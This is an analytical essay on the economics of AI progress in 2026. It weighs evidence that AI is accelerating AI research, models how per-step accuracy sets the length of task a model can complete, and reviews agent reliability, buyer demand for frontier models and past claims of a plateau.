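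The offers therefore reflect what employers expect scarce know-how to be worth. They can't be converted into a cost per benchmark point, because a company may also pay to keep someone away from a rival, and the researcher's results will depend on compute, colleagues and luck. Higher pay also doesn't increase the number of experienced researchers in the short run. If every company doubles its offers for the same few hundred people, research spending rises sharply but the amount of research hardly changes.

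Economists who study whether ideas are getting harder to find have to adjust for researchers' pay, because a rise in pay would otherwise look like a fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues did this by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives an effective number of researchers.

### When research gets harder

The chip industry kept up its steady pace only by employing ever more researchers. A simple model of research explains how that works, and when progress slows down:

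g = c · S^λ · A^(−β).

Here g is the growth rate of the technology, S is research effort, and A is the technology's current level. The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder progress becomes as discoveries accumulate.

If research effort stays constant, the technology keeps improving at the same percentage rate when β is zero. If β is above zero, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If β is below zero, past discoveries make new ones easier and growth speeds up.

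The 18-fold rise in chip researchers that Bloom and colleagues found implies a value for β. Chip density doubled roughly 21 times between the early 1970s and 2014, so each doubling took about 15 percent more researchers than the last. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2. These increases compound. In 2014, with only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, the industry would have needed about 36 years for its next doubling.

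AI research differs from chip research because better AI can itself do some of the research. If doubling the efficiency of AI software, A, lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then research effort S is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ − β).

| Research effort | Values of the exponents | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | β = 0 | Constant |
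| Constant | β > 0 | Falls |
| Grows n percent a year | β > 0 | Settles at λn/β percent a year |
| Grows in proportion to A | λ < β | Falls |
| Grows in proportion to A | λ > β | Rises |

Progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty rises. Nobody knows whether that is true of AI research. The chip industry's figure of 0.2 doesn't apply to it, because that figure describes a different technology with a different measure of progress. AI systems that do research also need compute for their experiments, and running more of these systems on the same chips doesn't provide any.

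In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two METR researchers and seven economists worked through simple models of how AI may speed up AI research (METR, 2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that models inspired by economics make runaway growth look easier than it is. The paper emphasises generation time, which is how long each round of this process takes. Growth heads towards infinity at a definite date only if generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential. Large training runs usually take three or four months, so a lot would have to change before a generation took days.

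### Naam's case that the loop is weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

He estimates the loop's current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. At a strength of 1, each round of improvement would be as large as the one before, which is enough for the loop to sustain itself. At 0.2, an improvement of one unit leads to a further 0.2 units, which lead to another 0.04, and so on, so all the later rounds together add only a quarter of the original improvement.

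*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's reasons. In OpenAI's data, AI completes only short pieces of the research process by itself. Each increase in capability should speed up research less than the previous one. Faster progress requires exponentially more compute and money. When Naam wrote in September 2026, he saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

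The last of these looks less convincing now. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set its record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR published its evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's losses had also been falling unusually fast since February.

The claim that progress is getting more expensive has better support. Smith reports an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has required more research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If their spending figures are not adjusted for prices, part of the increase could reflect higher pay and scarce chips. Even an increase that remained after adjusting for prices would not show that progress must slow over time, because their curve plots progress against spending rather than time.

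Naam's argument about capability has a similar problem with its horizontal axis. Whether each gain in capability adds less to research speed depends on the units used to measure capability, and points on the Epoch index may not all be the same size. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that index in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and infer the opposite, that each additional point has recently multiplied the speed of software research by more than the point before. Their result depends on the same uncertain units, so it can't settle the question either.

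The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues, according to Smith, that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from poor to better than the best people within a few years. In both fields, he says, people can check the answers and give a model thousands of rounds of practice. That is true of making a training program run faster, but less true of choosing which problem to work on. METR found that current models still do poorly on tasks that call for judgement.

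### The evidence from Anthropic

METR found that Anthropic has been improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, which is the strongest public evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

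Few people expected such a large speed-up so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take that finding largely on trust. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR does not accept payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

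If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. This is because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, AI mainly helps with algorithms, which are only one factor in effective compute.

Epoch AI estimates twelvefold yearly growth, fourfold from training compute and threefold from algorithms. Doubling that pace means growing 144-fold (12 × 12) in a year. If training compute still grows fourfold, algorithms have to supply a factor of 36 instead of 3, which is 3.3 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, and she uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

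To improve algorithms, researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as time. If labour and compute matter equally and compute stays fixed, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that AI may now have to make researchers about 10 times as fast to maintain the doubled pace. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times.

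A tenfold speed-up is a very strong claim, because it means that AI saves at least 90 percent of the time researchers would otherwise need, including time spent thinking, planning and reading results. Other figures from Anthropic suggest that this is too high, or at least that the speed-up happened very recently. The company reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one week of July, AI-driven work used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That small share doesn't rule out a large saving of time, though, since people may direct experiments that AI largely designs and codes.

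Anthropic could also have achieved the same acceleration with less help from AI if it gave its researchers more compute. This is the argument of Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A company needs about 7.4 times the labour to triple software progress if its compute stays the same, but only three times the labour if its compute also triples. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy compute for more experiments, and that counting this compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute his argument, because compute for experiments is separate. But his argument rests on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and the public figures on its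 total spending are not enough to confirm that it did.

### How much the 2027 forecasts depend on this

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, inferred from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its normal pace. A pace of 1.9 times normal is 0.9 above normal, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7, which gives 1.7. Other plausible inputs give much lower figures.

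| Total pace at Anthropic | Share of the increase due to AI | Pace with the AI effect alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (METR's main estimate) | 80% | 1.72 times |
| 1.9 times | 50% | 1.45 times |
| 1.4 times (including other developers' models) | 80% | 1.32 times |
| 1.4 times | 50% | 1.20 times |

All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

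The group's methods agree less closely than the headline suggests. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and using the staff's own estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. These simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which the group's full model includes. When they kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, the model's median date moved to February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

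Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. They mostly concluded that the model had been wrong. But such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt the measurement, especially since other reasonable analyses of the same data give speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. The February date depends on the 1.7 estimate and is no more reliable than that estimate.

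### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much each new model speeds up research, which a company could measure. It could give similar teams the same compute and research problems, but limit some teams to last year's models. Comparing how long the teams took to find an improvement of a given size would show how much the newer models help, without relying on staff estimates or the units of a capability index. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the help was growing fast enough to offset harder problems.

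Records of compute would test Tadepalli's explanation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs and how the company divides its compute. A monthly series going back to 2024, unlike a single week in July, would show whether compute for experiments started growing faster when capabilities did.

The pace of progress over the next year will also help test these views. If Cotra is right that ideas are being used up faster, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the pace at twice its old level. If Naam is right that each new model adds less, Anthropic's pace should gradually slow towards the earlier trend unless the company buys much more compute. The AI Futures Project's forecasts instead imply that the pace will rise well beyond double during 2027, and that other developers that automate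 their research will speed up too.

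## What an extra point is worth

Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to a benchmark score, but it can be worth more than the 30 points between 50 and 80 percent. Much paid work consists of many steps, and one mistake can spoil the whole result. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will fail more often than not within four steps. At 99.9 percent, it can get through several hundred.

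### From step accuracy to task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the length of task a model can complete from its accuracy on a single step. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and one wrong step ruins the task. It then completes H steps in a row with probability p^H. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

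H · ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

A model that gets each step right 50 percent of the time can finish a one-step task half the time. Raising its accuracy to 80 percent adds only two steps to the length of task it can finish half the time, while going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 624. That length is inversely proportional to −ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. When accuracy is high, −ln(p) is almost equal to the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

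Steady growth in task length can therefore look like a sharp slowdown on a test of single steps. If the task length a model can complete half the time starts at one step and doubles every year, its step accuracy goes from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92, 96, 98 and 99, and the yearly gains shrink from 21 points to 1. Sinha and colleagues argue that the exponential growth of METR's time horizons is compatible with small and shrinking gains on short benchmarks.

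Returns to compute still diminish when measured by task length. If the error rate falls with compute C as C^(−k), task length grows only as C^k. With the ninth-power relation from image recognition, ten times the compute makes tasks about 1.3 times as long, and doubling their length takes 512 times the compute. The extra compute pays off only if the longer tasks are worth much more, or if enough users share the cost of training.

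### Adding numbers from a dictionary

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

The researchers tested two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), and made them answer without reasoning first. All except the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although a one-step test would have shown hardly any difference between most of them.

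Accuracy also fell as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were no less vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

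Reasoning removed this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Deleting earlier history also helped models that didn't reason, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

In the final test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, failed at four words, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. The right-hand column below shows the accuracy per step, calculated with the formula, for the leading models of mid-2025.

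| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than a fifth of a point per step, but GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. The first assumption failed in the dictionary experiment. Qwen3-32B would have lasted 69 turns at a constant accuracy of 99 percent, but it lasted fewer than 15. The formula overestimates the length of task a model can complete if the model's errors lead to more errors.

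When errors are concentrated in a few jobs, the formula underestimates the length of job a model can complete. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine jobs out of ten and gets 90 percent of the steps right on the tenth. Its average step accuracy is 99 percent, so the formula predicts that it will complete half of all 69-step jobs, but it will complete about 90 percent.

Self-correction can matter as much as accuracy. If a model gets 99 percent of steps right and then repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only 0.1 percent of steps stay wrong, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Programming tools make such repairs easy, because a failed test reveals the mistake and the model can undo the change. Other mistakes, such as sending a payment to the wrong person, may be impossible to reverse.

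Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where a model can choose among many actions and several plans may be correct. The steps in such work also differ in difficulty. If the model nearly always gets one step of a project wrong, better accuracy on the other steps is worth almost nothing.

### Work that needs every part right

The economist Michael Kremer described a similar effect in human work in 1993. His O-ring model takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simplified version, a product is worth B if all n parts are right and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is

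V = B · q1 · q2 · … · qn,

where each q is the probability that one part is right. For a product that has ten parts and is worth $1,000, the values are as follows.

| Quality of each part | Expected value | Gain per point of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 | – |
| 80% | $107 | $4 |
| 90% | $349 | $24 |
| 99% | $904 | $62 |
| 99.9% | $990 | $95 |

Each point is worth more than the one before, but the last step adds little in total because the product is already close to its full value. With more parts, the large gains come at higher levels of quality.

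The value of improving one part also depends on how reliable the others are. Raising a single part from 80 to 90 percent adds $13 if the other nine are at 80 percent, but $91 if they are at 99 percent. A company whose staff and other systems rarely fail therefore has the most to gain from a better AI model.

Companies can also pay people to catch mistakes. Suppose a person would do a task for $10, checking the AI's version costs $3, redoing a failed one costs $10, and a failure that nobody catches costs $100. Assume also that checks catch every failure and that the AI itself costs almost nothing.

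| AI accuracy | Cost per task with checks | Cost per task without checks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| 90% | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| 99% | $3.10 | $1.00 |
| 99.9% | $3.01 | $0.10 |

Raising accuracy from 80 to 90 percent saves the company $1 per task. Going from 90 to 99 percent saves $3, because it becomes worthwhile to stop checking at about 96.7 percent. If an uncaught failure costs $10,000 instead of $100, that threshold rises to 99.97 percent, so going from 90 to 99 percent saves only 90 cents.

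### Agent reliability in 2026

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also distinguish assistance from automation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen a great deal.

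They ran each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. Their reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to these changes and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse on reworded instructions.

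One of their measures of consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. A task that it always completes, or always fails, scores 1, and one that it completes half the time scores 0. An agent that fails the same tasks every time is therefore perfectly consistent, which is useful to know because its user can give those tasks to someone else.

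This measure must be high when accuracy is close to 100 percent. An agent with average accuracy of 90 percent must score at least 0.64, and one with 99 percent must score at least 0.96. So consistency between runs is a separate problem mainly when accuracy is well below 100 percent. The finding also comes from two benchmarks, one of them very small, with one software setup for each, and other setups might give different results.

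Better warnings of failure can be worth more than higher accuracy. In the cost example above, an agent that is right 90 percent of the time and flags exactly the tasks it fails would cost $1.30 per task, because people would check and redo only those. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time but gives no warning would cost $3.50. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' average confidence matches their success rate better than before. But on GAIA, the models' confidence had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

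Average scores also don't show how severe the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues compare this with aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks could not show that an agent meets a standard like that.

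### What buyers choose

For many tasks, existing models are already good enough. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) represents this by assuming that each buyer needs some minimum quality and pays nothing for a model below it. An improvement then attracts only buyers whose minimum lies between the old quality and the new, and buyers who were already satisfied gain nothing from it.

Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, are consistent with this. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) matched OpenRouter's traffic to models' scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. In late 2025, the models that developers used for programming scored an average of 51, compared with 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. The best model available scored more than 70, but 90 percent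 of tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less.

The pattern continued in 2026. The investor Tunguz found in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026) that about 84 percent of tokens among OpenRouter's leading models came from models that scored more than 10 percent below the best. In one week of August, the six models that carried 80 percent of the traffic had about 77 percent of the top score and cost 50 cents per million tokens on average, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the most popular model in early December was a low-cost one from DeepSeek, with eight times the weekly tokens of the most popular Anthropic model.

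A lead in quality also seems to attract fewer developers than it used to. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported in October 2026 that a ten-point lead in intelligence brings a model 20 percent more developer traffic, down from nearly 69 percent in late 2025. The comparison appears to combine OpenRouter's traffic with Artificial Analysis' scores. The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026), an automated analysis of 26 popular models, found no detectable link between scores and traffic. Its 95 percent interval for a ten-point lead runs from about half as much traffic to about 49 percent more, which includes 20 percent but not 69. This is weak evidence because the analysis included only already popular models, and leaving out unpopular ones can hide a link.

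One likely reason for the decline is that the alternatives have improved. According to Tunguz, the best open-weight model averaged 47.5 percent of the top score in the three months from November 2025, and 70.9 percent in the three months to May 2026. As cheap models become good enough for more buyers, fewer need the leading model, even if its advantage on hard tasks is as valuable as ever.

The size of the decline is harder to interpret, because ten points on the index may not mean the same thing at both dates. Demirer and colleagues put the best model of December 2025 above 70, while the best score for November 2025 in Tunguz's chart is 37. Artificial Analysis presumably rebuilt the index in between.

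Token counts also understate demand for expensive models. A model that costs 40 times as much per token as its rivals accounts for half of all spending with just 2.4 percent of the tokens. Tunguz cites an estimate by the payments company Ramp that Claude Fable 5 brought in about 75 percent as much revenue in July 2026 as OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenRouter's figures also leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as many users of frontier models do.

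Even in Ramp's spending data, though, the best model was not the most popular. Fable 5 accounted for 8 percent of spending on Anthropic's models in July, compared with 28 percent for the older Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). Anthropic's total annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, so its customers were buying much more AI, but mostly not the most capable version.

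Many developers switch when a better model costs the same. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over its predecessor's traffic almost one for one. They also found that the average price developers paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025, although the price of any given level of intelligence fell steeply. Developers evidently used much of the saving to buy better models. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that, late in 2026, most of the traffic that the software company Vercel tracks ran on models less than two months old. Developers may have chosen some of those models for their low price.

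*Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) asks whether frontier models now offer more than most customers can use. About 80 percent of OpenRouter's volume went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens. Traffic to the most expensive models fell by a third in five weeks, but only because one company cut a popular model's price, which moved it into a cheaper category. Without that change, traffic to expensive models would have risen by 2 percent, while the whole market grew by 68 percent.

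Selland concludes that usage data can't answer the question, because they record which model a customer chose, not which one the job needed. He proposes running real business tasks on models across the full price range to find the cheapest one that meets a standard set in advance.

### Which tasks reward the last points

The value of the last points depends mainly on how many steps rely on each other, how much harm an uncaught mistake does, and how easy mistakes are to find.

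| Kind of work | Example | Value of the last points |
|---|---|---|
| Short and low-stakes | Trivia, casual translation | Little, once a model is good enough |
| Short and easy to check | A small program with good tests | Moderate, mainly from fewer repeated attempts |
| Long, with steps that build on each other | A software project that an agent does alone | High, since halving uncorrected errors doubles the possible length |
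| Costly or impossible to undo | Payments, changes to a live database | High, but mostly once errors are rare enough to stop checking every action |
| One success is enough | An open mathematics problem with a proof checker | Little from greater reliability, a lot from solving harder problems |

Programming appears in two rows because the length of the job matters more than the field. The same model can be more than good enough to write one function but far too unreliable to maintain a large system by itself.

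In mathematics, a model that finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts can be very useful, because a proof checker rejects the other 999. Raising its success rate on problems it can already solve only saves compute. Solving a problem that no earlier model could solve may be worth far more, even if it hardly changes the average score.

Since prices fall so fast, paying extra now for the last points makes sense mainly when waiting two or three years would cause large losses. Tunguz names security design as one of the clearest cases for using the best available model. A company that waits for a cheaper model to find a flaw in its software gives attackers with better models time to find it first.

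## How investors and analysts read a flattening curve

People who buy shares in AI companies are mostly paying for future profits, so they look for early signs of how large those profits will be. A flattening benchmark curve seems to be one. Pessimists argue that flattening scores mean future models will improve little, so revenue will grow too slowly for companies to earn back what they spend on data centres.

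| Step in the argument | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scores flatten, so future models improve little | The same slowdown on unsaturated tests and combined indexes | The test is saturated, or a new training method restarts progress |
| Models improve little, so revenue grows slowly | Sales that follow capability more closely than price or customers' experience with AI | Customers keep finding new uses for existing models |
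| Revenue grows slowly, so companies don't earn back their spending | Profit margins, payment obligations and the useful life of the chips | Companies cut research, or running the models gets cheaper |

Suppose an investor is sure that scores are flattening, and gives each of the three steps an 80 percent chance of holding if the one before it holds. The whole argument then has a 51 percent chance of being right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). AI shares are still risky, because companies could lose their investment even while models improve quickly, for example by building more data centres than their customers need.

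### Three announcements of a plateau

Claims that progress was stalling drew wide attention in April 2024, November 2024 and August 2025. The table compares the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of a leading model around each date with a score that a later model reached within about a year.

| Claim | A leading model at the time | A later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, after GPT-4 Turbo | 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus) | 147 (o3, April 2025) | about 20 |
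| November 2024, reports on the next models | 137 (o1-mini) | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 13 |
| August 2025, after GPT-5 | 150 (GPT-5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 12.5 |

The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so none of the three claims came just before an unusually slow year. But each contained some accurate observations.

In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus disputed a claim that the capabilities of language models doubled every 5 to 14 months. He pointed out that the study behind the claim had instead measured how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance was falling. He then plotted MMLU scores and found huge gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only a small one from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, thirteen months later.

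Marcus acknowledged that this evidence was limited, because a model that scores 85 percent can't gain another 30 points, and he thought the practical ceiling might be 95. So he also looked at Connections, a New York Times word puzzle on which models still scored far below the 90 percent or so that bright people can manage. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo was modest there too. He added that five to seven newer models had caught up with GPT-4 but none was decisively ahead.

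This was a fair description of the preceding year, in which Claude 3 Opus had beaten GPT-4 by just 0.3 points on Epoch AI's index. But the index began to rise faster around the time Marcus published, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models five months later. Marcus could not have known from the scores of existing models how well a new training method would work.

Marcus called his evidence tentative, but he was bolder in warning that OpenAI's $86 billion valuation could come to look like a "WeWork moment", after the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed in 2019. OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and about $13 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. Customers hadn't lost interest, but the company's net loss grew from $5.1 billion to around $38.5 billion,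 so rising revenue alone doesn't refute his warning.

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what anonymous employees of AI companies told reporters in November 2024. They said OpenAI's next model, Orion, had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. They also said Google's next Gemini was improving more slowly than its developers expected and Anthropic's schedule for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped.

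The heads of the labs disagreed about what this meant. Altman said there was no wall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw no evidence of levelling off but said progress could stop at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads a rival lab, said the age of scaling was over and an age of discovery had returned. According to Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall*, technology shares that had soared on the promise of AI might have to adjust.

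Sophie Lebrecht, chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI, gave Tech Brew the interpretation that proved most accurate. She thought performance was saturating in pretraining but could still improve a lot through later training. Three months later, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, with a loss only 3 percent below GPT-4o's, while its reasoning models improved rapidly. The employees had been right about their own projects, but outsiders mistook a disappointing stage of training for a limit on AI as a whole. Even pretraining started to yield large gains again in 2026.

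### GPT-5 and the sports car

By August 2025, sceptics had an argument that accounted for reasoning models. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his recent New Yorker article, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that pretraining had produced the big leaps up to GPT-4 and then run into diminishing returns, so companies turned to later training. He compared pretraining to building a car and later training to souping it up. Newport expected later training to raise scores on particular benchmarks without producing further large leaps in practical ability.

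GPT-5's reception seemed to support him. Newport judged the model slightly better than earlier ones for some uses and worse for others. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to get GPT-4o back, and Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index but only about 3 above o3, which had come out four months earlier. Reviewers who compared GPT-5 with the model they had been using saw a small improvement, which is normal when releases are frequent. The petition is weak evidence about capability, since people may prefer a chatbot for its manner.

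In the following months, the time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 12. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos, from general release, claiming it was too good at finding unknown security flaws, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). Newport could reply that these gains were concentrated in programming and related work, as his argument predicts. That reply has some merit, because the combined indexes also lean towards tasks that software can check.

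Marcus made a version of the claim to Newport that doesn't depend on benchmarks, saying he didn't hear many companies say that the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024. Revenue provides a rough test. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times its level a year earlier. Companies may buy AI because their competitors do, or because it has become cheaper, so this growth doesn't prove that AI helps them, though it would be surprising if usefulness had stalled.

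### The AI100 report

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the third assessment, which a panel of 12 published on 10 November 2026. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks scaling is reaching its limits, because new high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more reasoning time.

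An investor could easily misread this forecast about where progress will come from as a forecast that progress will slow. The point about cost agrees with what is known about returns per dollar. The claim that scaling is reaching its limits is harder to reconcile with 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining losses fell steeply and the company trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. The panel warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". Epoch AI reported a record score for Claude Fable 5.2 one day after publication, but the year that would properly test the panel's view has barely begun.

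The panel also concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way". Investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, and Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 percent of US stock market gains in 2025. Yet the panel finds no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. This finding isn't evidence of a technical plateau, because businesses may take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, even if models were improving at record speed.

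Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies about their AI investments in June 2026 and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". In 40 percent of them, AI had reduced costs by less than 10 percent. Altman called companies' concern about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that customers were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. Anthropic's revenue still rose by nearly half in the following quarter, although much more slowly than in the quarter before. Cost savings are also a narrow measure, because a company can use AI to do more work rather than to spend less on the same work.

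### Whether "good enough" ends demand

Start-up investors can welcome a flattening curve. In August 2026, Olivia Moore of a16z argued that better models now bring diminishing returns for many tasks, which favours cheaper products. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, replied that people have been calling models good enough since GPT-4.

Moore and Ball can both be right, because Moore's point is about individual tasks and Ball's is about overall demand. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #172* that the returns to capability follow an S-curve for most tasks, so improvement beyond what a task requires adds little.

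Suppose customers would spend $10 billion a year on tasks that need a model with an ECI score of 130, $10 billion on tasks that need 150, and $10 billion on tasks that need 170. When the best model goes from 130 to 150, customers with the easiest tasks gain nothing and can wait for a cheaper model. But total demand doubles, because the second group can start buying. A survey of existing customers wouldn't show this, since people don't buy AI for tasks it can't yet do.

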